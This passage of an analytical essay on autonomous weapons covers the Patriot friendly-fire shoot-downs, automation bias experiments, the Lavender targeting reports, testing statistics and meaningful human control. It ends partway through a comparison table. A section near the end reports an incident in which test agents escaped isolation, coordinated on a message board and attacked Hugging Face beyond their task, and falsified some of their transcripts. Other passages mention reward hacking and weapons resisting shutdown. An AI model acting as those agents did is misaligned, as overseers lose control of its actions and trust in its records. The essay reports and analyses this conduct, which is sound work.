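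If each review takes 10 seconds, our supervisor would be busy 17% of the time at one attack a minute and 83% at five. She would pass the 70% threshold at a little over four attacks a minute. That threshold comes from a different task, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the faster raid is too much for one person.

Whether ten seconds is enough also depends on what she has to judge. She may have time to see that an ice-cream van isn't a missile launcher, but probably not to notice that the building behind a real launcher is a clinic, find out whether patients are inside and weigh their lives against the value of destroying the launcher.

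### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Human supervision has had one of its best-documented combat tests in Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic one, according to a 2017 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) by John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three airmen. A battery also wrongly tracked a second American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* (2005). The same batteries appear to have intercepted nine Iraqi missiles. Friendly aircraft thus made up two of eleven engagements, or 18%, a rate the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable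 in a report.

Eleven engagements are too few to establish a reliable error rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot batteries. With so many chances for a mistake, even a very rare failure was likely.

In the British case, people made the decision to fire. A board of inquiry for the UK Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that Patriot's software had classified a Tornado returning to base as a missile aimed at radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had focused more on generic threats than on the threats they would meet in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as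 its course changed.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on Pentagon autonomy policy, describes a different failure in the American case. After the Tornado was shot down, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire them. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, which was actually a US Navy F/A-18, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The computer was still in automatic mode, so it fired without anyone giving an order to shoot. By readying the launchers, the crew had unintentionally allowed the weapon to fire unless someone stopped it, when before it had needed their permission.

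The official findings included several causes. MIT Technology Review recounted that the Defense Science Board found the United States had sent more batteries than the Iraqi threat justified and had set its 40 batteries to operate with a high degree of automation. SpaceNews (2005) reported that the board thought operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board also cited identification systems that worked badly and a failure to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors.

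The Army had already reported in an internal briefing that Patriot controllers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (July 2003). Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that in 2004 the chief of air defence, Major General Michael Vane, asked researchers to look into what he called a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

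The crews had reasons for their trust. Slides from an MIT course (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004) list flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. Crews also feared chemical or nuclear warheads. According to estimates in the slides, a missed missile could kill thousands of people, and a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. Assuming 1,000 deaths against 10, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the track is a missile exceeds about 1%.

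This is the best argument for a veto in missile defence, even though some friendly aircraft will be shot down. But it depends on the worst case. Against missiles with small conventional warheads, the harm from delay and the harm from mistaken strikes are much closer. The comparison is also quite different for our twenty munitions, since an air-defence truck that survives another ten minutes may endanger a few pilots, while a mistaken strike may kill everyone in a clinic.

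### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on the machine's advice despite contradictory evidence.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though accurate instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

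Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, studies how people work with automation, including in weapons. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argued that people tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. In later work on interfaces for planning missile strikes, she added that a screen can act as a "moral buffer", because operators may feel that the computer made the decision and so feel less answerable for it.

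The approval design does not protect the supervisor from automation bias, and giving her more time helps only if she uses it to check. In the formula above, bias lowers *d*, the share of mistakes that she catches. If that share falls from four in five to one in five, she approves four times as many mistaken attacks.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues studied something closer to a targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Across two experiments, more than 550 participants saw a quick series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, said which it showed and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot also gave an opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, most participants reversed their judgement, and overall accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than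 chance.

The participants were not soldiers, and the images passed so quickly that participants had good reason to doubt their own memory. Deferring to an adviser can be reasonable if you believe it saw more than you did. Still, the experiment shows that people can defer to worthless advice in a task where they know that a mistake means killing civilians.

How much people rely on AI advice depends partly on how much they know about AI. In an experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much,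 and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

This survey of the general public involved no danger, commander or fatigue, so it doesn't show how often a trained crew would make mistakes. But an officer who has had one short course on a new targeting system might well belong to the group that trusts it too much.

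### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that recommended people in Gaza as targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and got through dozens a day. According to the report, officers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army had found from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

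The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Like Habsora, Lavender only recommends targets and is not itself a weapon. It belongs at level 2 or 3 on Sharkey's scale, where humans are supposed to have a substantial role.

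If the officers' account is accurate, the human reviewer contributed almost nothing. An officer who reviewed 60 names at 20 seconds each would finish in 20 minutes, and at a 10% error rate about six of the names would be wrong. Checking that the target is a man catches a mistake only if the software has marked a woman, so it would miss a male teacher or policeman mistaken for a fighter.

The pace also had a different cause from Patriot's. The officers described pressure from superiors to produce more targets. No missile was in the air, and according to the report, the army often struck the men at home. The testimony describes how an army could keep a human in the loop for every strike and still get very little human judgement, but six people's accounts can't establish how common the 20-second review was.

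### Can training, design and a slower pace restore judgement?

Defenders of supervised weapons can reasonably reply that Patriot crews had the wrong training, the wrong settings and poor information, and that an army can change each of these. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. The Department of Defense directive now requires screens to show clearly which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, to report the system's status, and to give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must train operators in what the system can't do as well as what it can.

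The record of the Patriot crews supports the case for training. If their skills atrophied because they practised for only one threat, practice against a wider range should restore some of those skills. Hawley concludes in his CNAS paper that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Horowitz and Kahn's finding that over-reliance levels off as knowledge increases also supports training.

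A 2025 medical trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is less encouraging. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, but for half of the doctors the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and were not under the pressure of combat. Their training clearly did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

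Better design helps too, if armed forces adopt it. In 2017, 14 years after the Patriot accidents, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of three military accidents and of software upgrades during the 2021 Kabul airlift, reports that the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators used to older equipment. *Machine Failing* traces the collision, the Patriot accidents and the *Vincennes* shoot-down to flaws in how the armed forces acquire systems and develop software. Many of the conditions for good supervision are therefore set years before an operator uses the system, although the operator is often the first to be blamed.

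The *Vincennes* case also shows that human approval does not by itself prevent mistaken attacks. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but some of the crew misread the data and reported that it was descending toward them, and the captain approved the launch. A clearer display of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have saved 290 lives, as might a system that blocked firing at a climbing aircraft on a civilian route.

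Known faults can go unfixed for a long time. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as saying that the problem behind the Patriot shoot-downs was "not exactly a surprise". The board was puzzled that a robust fix had never attracted enough support. The reply that supervision can be made to work is therefore stronger as a claim about what is technically possible than as a prediction of what armies will do.

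Slowing the pace is the best remedy for the twenty munitions, because loitering munitions can wait. The supervisor's software could hold proposals in a queue and release no more than two a minute. She could then spend 20 seconds on each, stay just below the 70% workload threshold and finish all twenty in ten minutes. If the force allowed the full two hours, she could have several minutes for each target. During the wait, however, vehicles may drive off and the enemy may shoot down circling munitions.

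A Patriot crew has to decide whether to fire before the incoming missile arrives. The weapons that leave the least time for human judgement are often defensive ones like this, which mostly fire at objects in the sky. Many weapons that hunt for targets on the ground, where civilians live, could allow more time. With several minutes and a clear picture, a supervisor might notice an ambulance outside the clinic and call off the ninth munition, even if no map showed the building. But she would need a working radio link, and an enemy with air-defence vehicles to protect would probably try to jam it.

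## In what ways can a weapon's decisions be unforeseeable?

If the enemy jams the radio link, the supervisor can't call off any of the twenty munitions. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains that to control an unsupervised machine, people must be able to predict how it will behave, including when it will fail, and correct it when it does. Without the link, the commander can rely only on her predictions of what the munitions will do.

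Critics often use "unpredictable" to describe very different problems with autonomous weapons. A weapon's map may be out of date, its software may mistake a van for a launcher, or the weapon may reach its goal in a way that nobody considered. Better maps help only with the first problem.

### Predicting an attack, predicting a rate and explaining a strike

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which someone can say what an AI system will do. The definition covers correct results as well as errors. Our commander can't say which trucks her munitions will destroy, even if every strike turns out to be lawful. Taddeo and colleagues add that a system without any design error can still produce results that are formally correct but unwanted.

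Some of this uncertainty comes from the environment, not from AI. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is extremely reliable, its operators can't know exactly what it will do because they don't know what is in the tunnels.

Predicting how often something will happen is often much easier than predicting each case. Insurers can estimate how many houses will burn in a year without knowing which ones. If 1% of the munitions' strikes are wrongful, the commander can expect an average of 0.2 wrongful strikes per raid of twenty. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. She can know these figures without knowing which strike will be wrongful.

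The average also doesn't show how the mistakes are grouped. All twenty munitions carry the same software, so a scene that causes one to make a mistake may cause the rest to make it too. Scharre warns that a fault shared by many autonomous weapons could make them all fail at once. An average of 0.2 wrongful strikes per raid could mean a single mistake in one raid out of five, which a commander might accept, or twenty mistakes in one raid out of a hundred, which the same commander might not.

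Being able to explain a strike afterwards is different from being able to predict it. Holland Michel distinguishes predictability, or whether a system does what people expect, from understandability, or whether people can understand why it does it. A landmine is easy to understand, but nobody can predict who will step on it. An image classifier may have a very steady error rate on familiar pictures even though its engineers can't explain why it got a particular one wrong.

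An inquiry into the strike beside the clinic would need to explain the munition's decision. If the munition's log recorded a 97% match with a launcher, investigators could tell that the score passed the threshold, but not what in the image produced it. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating between targets if nobody can explain its result. Investigators would face this problem whether or not the law permits such weapons.

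### Surroundings that differ from the plan

A speaker at a 2016 ICRC expert meeting said that every autonomous weapon has a model of the environment in which it can operate. Outside that environment, or if the environment changes unexpectedly, the weapon's behaviour becomes unpredictable.

This can happen without a malfunction. If the clinic opened only a week before the strike, the ninth munition can identify its launcher correctly and still kill patients nobody expected to be there. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the civilian example of a self-driving car that must take a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route has closed.

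A change in traffic alone can greatly increase the share of targets that are wrong. Suppose the munitions' software recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for launchers. In an area with 100 launchers and 100 trucks, it would pick out 95 launchers and one truck, so about 1% of its targets would be wrong. If most of the launchers then leave and civilian traffic returns, there may be 10 launchers and 1,000 trucks. The same software would now pick out nine or ten launchers and ten trucks, so about half of its targets would be wrong.

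Engineers call this label shift. Launchers and trucks look the same, but their proportions have changed. A test report that gives only the share of correct attacks would badly mislead a commander, because that share depends on how many civilians are on the road.

### Inputs unlike the training data

In other cases the software misidentifies what is in front of it. Engineers train recognition software on a large set of examples, and its performance can fall quickly on anything too different from them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this brittleness and notes that a person may consider the differences irrelevant. Its example is a targeting model that was trained on pictures of forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

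More varied training data helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Tuning the weapon to do well in those tests would improve the developers' results, but it might make the weapon perform worse in the tropics, where nobody has tested it.

War also changes what things look like. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of armies that change their uniforms during a conflict, which makes older training pictures a poor guide to who is a combatant. For our munitions, the equivalent might be a new camouflage net, snow on the roof of a truck or a type of farm vehicle missing from the training pictures.

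These examples illustrate a risk and aren't records of actual strikes. But the underlying weakness is well documented in civilian AI, and there is no obvious reason why a military image classifier would be free of it.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

An engineer can read the rules of Arkin's ethical governor to find out what it will do with a given description of a scene. A neural network is much harder to read, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of internal values adjusted during training, and no line of code defines what a launcher looks like. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) notes that even the people who run such a system don't fully understand the logic it has learned. At the time, engineers could not formally prove how a machine-learning system would behave, and the techniques for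 inspecting one were crude.

Suppose almost every launcher in the training pictures has a large tube pointing up from its roof. The network may have learned to identify launchers by the tube. It will do very well in tests, because the test pictures come from the same collection, and then in use it may mistake an ice-cream van with a fibreglass cone on top for a launcher. The van is an unfamiliar input, but the deeper problem is that nobody knew the network was relying on the tube. If an engineer had written that rule into the software, a colleague might have objected to it.

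Learning can also continue after deployment. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that this makes weapons less predictable, but that the amount of control lost varies. The loss may be small if the weapon can't learn during a mission, a restriction that Arkin and colleagues required. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting suggested letting a system adapt in some functions while strictly limiting it in others. For example, a munition might learn to fly better in strong wind while its target profile stays fixed.

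This restriction keeps the deployed version the same as the tested version throughout a mission, but it doesn't show what the network learned beforehand.

### Machines that react to other machines

Two systems that each behave as their engineers expect can still interact in unexpected ways. In financial markets, trading programs have reacted to one another's trades so quickly that prices collapsed before people understood what was happening. UNIDIR reports that some experts fear a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons trigger one another in the same way. Suppose a patrol robot treats a warning shot from across a border as an attack and fires back, and a robot on the other side then returns fire. Even if each army had tested its own robot thoroughly, it could not have tested it against the other army's.

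Something similar can happen inside a single weapon or among weapons on the same side. UNIDIR draws on the study of industrial accidents, in which a small failure spreads through a system whose parts depend closely on one another. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators did not believe some of their instruments because the readings didn't fit how they thought the plant could behave. Adding backups can make the problem worse because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Smoke from an early strike by one of the twenty munitions might change what the next ones detect.

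An enemy can cause such interactions deliberately by jamming links, feeding sensors false signals, setting out decoys, or studying how a weapon reacts and exploiting the pattern. This gives commanders a reason to want some unpredictability, as UNIDIR points out, because an enemy can more easily counter a weapon that always behaves the same way. Ideally, only the commander could predict how her weapons will behave, but an enemy who watches enough attacks may learn much of what she knows.

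### New means to a given goal

People sometimes call a machine "creative" when it reaches the goal they gave it by means they did not think of. This requires only a goal, a choice of actions and a method of training or search that favours whatever works, not imagination or a wish to disobey.

In a well-known example from about a decade ago, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets again and again instead of finishing the course (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Its designers wanted it to win races, but the game gave points for the targets. Engineers call this reward hacking.

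A more military example, from the ICRC's 2016 meeting, is a hypothetical ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom to choose its route. Its choice of target would be perfectly predictable, but it could drive through a village and harm civilians on the way. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon whose task is to reduce the sound of gunfire, and which attacks building sites and fireworks because they are loud.

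The most famous case is a story that a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told at a London conference in May 2023. In it, a simulated drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. When its operator forbade a strike, the drone killed the operator, and after its designers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets around the world reported this as a real simulation, but the Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. The story illustrates reward hacking quite well, but it is not evidence that any weapon has done this.

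A simple munition has little room for such behaviour because it can only circle, compare an image with a profile and dive. The risk grows when a machine can take more actions or its goal is vaguer. The goal "suppress the enemy's air defences in this region" leaves far more room for surprises than "dive on a vehicle that matches this profile".

### What 300 clean tests prove

Armed forces rely heavily on testing to estimate how often a weapon will go wrong. For example, engineers might present the munitions' software with 300 realistic encounters with civilian vehicles and find that it never attacks one.

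If the true chance of a wrongful attack per encounter is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 trials without a wrongful attack is (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so a weapon with an error rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 trials less than one time in twenty. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials passed without error, which here gives 3/300, or 1%.

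The true rate may be far lower than the bound. But the engineers would need about 3,000 clean trials to show that it is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

If each of the twenty munitions passes five civilian vehicles before it finds a launcher, the raid includes 100 encounters. With an error rate at the 1% bound, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. So 300 tests without an error can't rule out a weapon that would probably attack a civilian vehicle in a single raid. Statistics also can't determine what error rate is acceptable. Taddeo and colleagues propose reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practical", and accepting less risk where a decision has more serious effects.

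The trials must also be independent. If the engineers run only ten scenes 30 times each, they may learn little more than they would from ten separate trials. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate.

Civilian developers have faced the same difficulty even with far more data. UNIDIR reported in 2016 that Google had driven its self-driving cars more than two million kilometres on roads but still said it needed considerably more testing before production. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine what an equivalent programme would look like for weapons.

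The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) warns that autonomous systems may not always perform in real use as they did in testing. He calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", because people can be sure that some will happen but can't say what they will be.

More civilian traffic on the battlefield means more encounters, so the number of mistakes rises even if the error rate per encounter stays at or below 1%. New vehicles, smoke or snow can also raise the error rate itself, and the 300 trials give no upper limit on that increase.

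An adapting enemy is worse, because it doesn't choose scenes at random. If the software has a fault that appears in one scene out of a thousand, 300 random trials have a 74% chance of missing it. An enemy that discovers the fault can make it common by recreating that scene wherever it likes, perhaps to waste the munitions on empty trucks.

The 95% bound also stops applying when engineers retrain the software after a mistake, because the 300 clean trials tested the old model. The update may correct the mistake and introduce another. The new model is probably similar to the old one, but that is only the engineers' judgement, and they would have to repeat the tests to establish a new bound. An army at war may not want to take the time.

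Engineers can reduce these problems by adding software that detects unfamiliar inputs and makes the weapon hold fire. This may work well for snow or a strange vehicle, but it is unlikely to help with a launcher beside a clinic, because the launcher itself looks normal. Limits on where and how long a weapon operates can also keep it closer to the conditions it was tested in.

Testing is still useful. A weapon that fails ten of its 300 trials should clearly go back to its developers, and passing all 300 justifies some trust in it under similar conditions.

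### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed how far AI systems can depart from their instructions. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps and can use software tools. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards for the tests and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents got around these controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

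OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the activity was outside the scope of their task.

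Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. According to OpenAI, they took "dangerous actions that no human directed", though they were pursuing a task that people had set. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and 93% of the problems raised on the message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer the test asked for but had concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got it. They were wrong about OpenAI's version of the program, and the attack gained the agents nothing in the test.

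The incident was unforeseeable in several ways. The agents found new ways to reach their goal and influenced one another, and some of their tendencies came from training. OpenAI reports that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run for the main model, and that the training then reinforced them.

No one could have predicted the particular steps of the attack, but this type of behaviour may have been foreseeable. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents gaining forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant this was, but by then OpenAI had evidence that agents might communicate and leave their enclosure. A developer can therefore have good reason to expect a kind of misconduct without being able to predict any particular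 instance of it.

Explaining the attack afterwards was also difficult. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI, on the same day, still described the search for solutions online as a primary driver. The investigators had more than a thousand full transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, far more than a munition would normally leave behind. But agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that fully investigating such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

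Much of this doesn't apply to the weapons that armed forces use today. The agents were powerful general-purpose models with many tools and days to work, and many had tasks they could not solve. A loitering munition that compares images with a profile can't write to other munitions or look for another way to score well. We can't infer from the incident how often such a munition would confuse a truck with a launcher.

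The case is still a warning to armed forces about relying on limits that nobody has tested against the system itself. OpenAI's staff based their expectations on the belief that they had isolated the agents. A force that gives a group of weapons a broad goal and lets them communicate could likewise be wrong to assume that they will stay inside a kill box or obey a ban on attacks near hospitals. The parallel becomes closer as armed forces adopt general-purpose models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, a product for command and targeting tasks that the company Scale AI has demonstrated, and Shield AI's Hivemind, which can also coordinate swarms of drones.

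Colijn and Podar go much further and conclude that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons at all. Among other things, they expect some weapons may resist being switched off. The 2026 incident gives more reason to worry about capable agents, but it doesn't support such a general claim about weapons, many of which are far simpler.

### Are soldiers any more predictable?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders have never been able to foresee every decision in a battle. If our commander sent twenty soldiers into the area instead of twenty munitions, she wouldn't know which vehicles they would attack either. Soldiers panic, misread maps and fire on their own side, and some murder prisoners. Scharre, who stresses the dangers of autonomous weapons, accepts that people make deadly mistakes in war and commit atrocities on purpose.

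Participants at the ICRC's 2016 meeting discussed the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had to tell civilians from fighters in a split second. One speaker said people might never be able to predict how a machine would handle that situation. He added that a machine could wait longer than a soldier for signs that a person was a legitimate target, an advantage Arkin also claimed for robots. On this view, the fair comparison is between error rates. If a well-tested weapon makes fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers in the same conditions, it seems odd to reject it because nobody can foresee its individual mistakes.

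Critics answer that soldiers understand their orders. A soldier ordered to destroy air-defence vehicles doesn't need a separate instruction about ice-cream vans, because he knows what the order is for. Scharre similarly argues that common sense lets people depart from their instructions when the situation has changed. Miller adds that only human beings can follow a moral principle as such, and that a machine can at best follow some physical stand-in for it, such as the colour of a uniform.

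Soldiers are easier to predict than autonomous weapons in one important way, because a commander can imagine herself in a soldier's place. She can guess, for example, that exhausted troops who have just lost a friend may be dangerous to prisoners. She can't do the same with a weapon's image classifier, which may make mistakes she would never think to guard against, even if it makes fewer of them than a soldier would.

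Soldiers can also be sent to prison, which gives them a reason to follow the rules and means that someone can answer for a crime. A munition can't be deterred, but engineers can correct every copy of its software after one mistake, whereas punishing one soldier affects the others only if they take notice.

Neither understanding nor punishment guarantees good decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado understood their orders and had every reason not to kill allied airmen. Their training and equipment led them into an error that other crews might well have made too, so different people's mistakes can also have the same cause.

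The critics' reply is strongest when there is time to think. A soldier who reaches the launcher and sees patients at the clinic window can hold fire and ask the commander what to do. The munition will do that only if someone foresaw the need, built it to recognise a clinic and gave it a link to the commander, and if that link still works.

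## Can people control a weapon whose individual decisions they cannot foresee?

Our commander can't foresee which vehicles her twenty munitions will strike, but she chose the area, the two hours and the type of target. Much of the debate is about whether choices like these amount to control. Since 2013, people have mostly used the term "meaningful human control" in this debate.

### From a slogan to a set of conditions

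Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. The group called for such control over "individual attacks" and set three conditions, which *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) summarises. Those who plan an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the likely effects and why a system has suggested a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

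The phrase "meaningful human control" had become a major theme by May 2014, when the CCW held its first discussions of autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* attributes part of this success to "constructive ambiguity". Governments that disagreed about the weapons could all endorse the phrase because nobody had settled what it required.

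In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, proposed a very demanding definition of human control, which requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly if something changes. Horowitz and Scharre object that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone could not be called back once it was launched. They argue that if this kind of control has hardly ever existed in war, the definition is little help in understanding what autonomy changes.

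They also describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. This person fires the weapon but has no meaningful control over it. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies just as heavily on machines, since everything he knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. But unlike the person in the room, he understands what the information means and what the missile will do, and he uses that knowledge to judge whether the attack is lawful.

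Horowitz and Scharre derive three conditions from cases like these. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. The weapon must be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained. Horowitz and Scharre deliberately do not require that anyone be able to recall the weapon after launch.

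Moyes developed his account with the political scientist Heather Roff in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for CCW delegates. They want predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability to some standard. They say that in war people must exercise this control over each individual attack. Approving an operation does not give a general this control over the attacks within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. Roff and Moyes worry that armies will otherwise stretch the word "attack" until a single legal judgement covers largely unrelated strikes.

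The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract theory in 2018. Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology who disagrees with them, quotes their two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, which can include plain facts, such as that an object is a tank. The second, tracing, requires that we can trace what the system does back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

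Tracking doesn't obviously require anyone to watch the weapon. In principle, a munition that reliably held fire near clinics could satisfy it without a radio link, while one whose supervisor approved everything would fail.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think it's a mistake to look for one standard that suits every weapon. They start with three roles that a human must always fill:

- as a **fail-safe actor**, the person prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians
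- as an **accountability attractor**, the person has enough control for a court to hold them criminally responsible
- as a **moral agency enactor**, the person ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, decides about people's lives

Their default, based on these roles, is that a person chooses each target. States would write any exception as an "if-then" rule that sets the level of control according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works.

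### Do the twenty munitions pass?

Suppose first that the munitions have no working radio link. They could still pass Horowitz and Scharre's test. The commander consciously decides to release them, and we can assume that she is trained and that engineers have tested the weapon. But to judge whether the release is lawful, she also needs to know roughly how many civilian vehicles are in the box and how often the software mistakes them for launchers. If nobody can tell her the error rate in these surroundings, the munitions fail the test.

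For Roff and Moyes, much depends on whether the raid is one attack or twenty. They accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, but they leave open how far and how long it can extend. A single judgement might well cover an air-defence battery parked around one hill. It is much harder to see how it could cover vehicles scattered over 100 square kilometres that the munitions find at different times over two hours, so the munitions probably fail Roff and Moyes's test.

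They also fail on tracking. The clinic is a strong reason not to strike the launcher beside it, but the ninth munition doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach the same conclusion about autonomous weapons in general, because they think such weapons can't follow the reasoning the law requires or adapt to everything morally relevant around them. Tracing is easier to satisfy, since a well-trained commander may understand the weapon and its weaknesses.

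Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject the launch most firmly, because it is an offensive mission against occupied vehicles, civilians may be nearby, and the munitions loiter. They call limits set in advance "boxed autonomy" and think these are insufficient unless the space and time are so small that we can reliably trace the choice of targets to a person.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use the example of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. If a crew identifies a line of tanks and fires several missiles, which coordinate so that no two hit the same tank, the crew has chosen the targets even though nobody assigned a tank to each missile. If Brimstone instead searches a kill box for anything that matches its target description, Amoroso and Tamburrini think a link between the human and the target is missing, though they call this a borderline case. They point out that an early Royal Air Force version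 worked only in this autonomous mode. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force had the missile modified so that a person could mark the target with a laser.

None of these writers discusses our invented case, but their conditions suggest the following verdicts on three versions of it.

| Account | 100 km² box, no link | Same box, supervisor can veto | One column that the commander has identified |
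|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Pass if she knows enough about traffic and errors | Pass on the same terms, with less risk | Pass |
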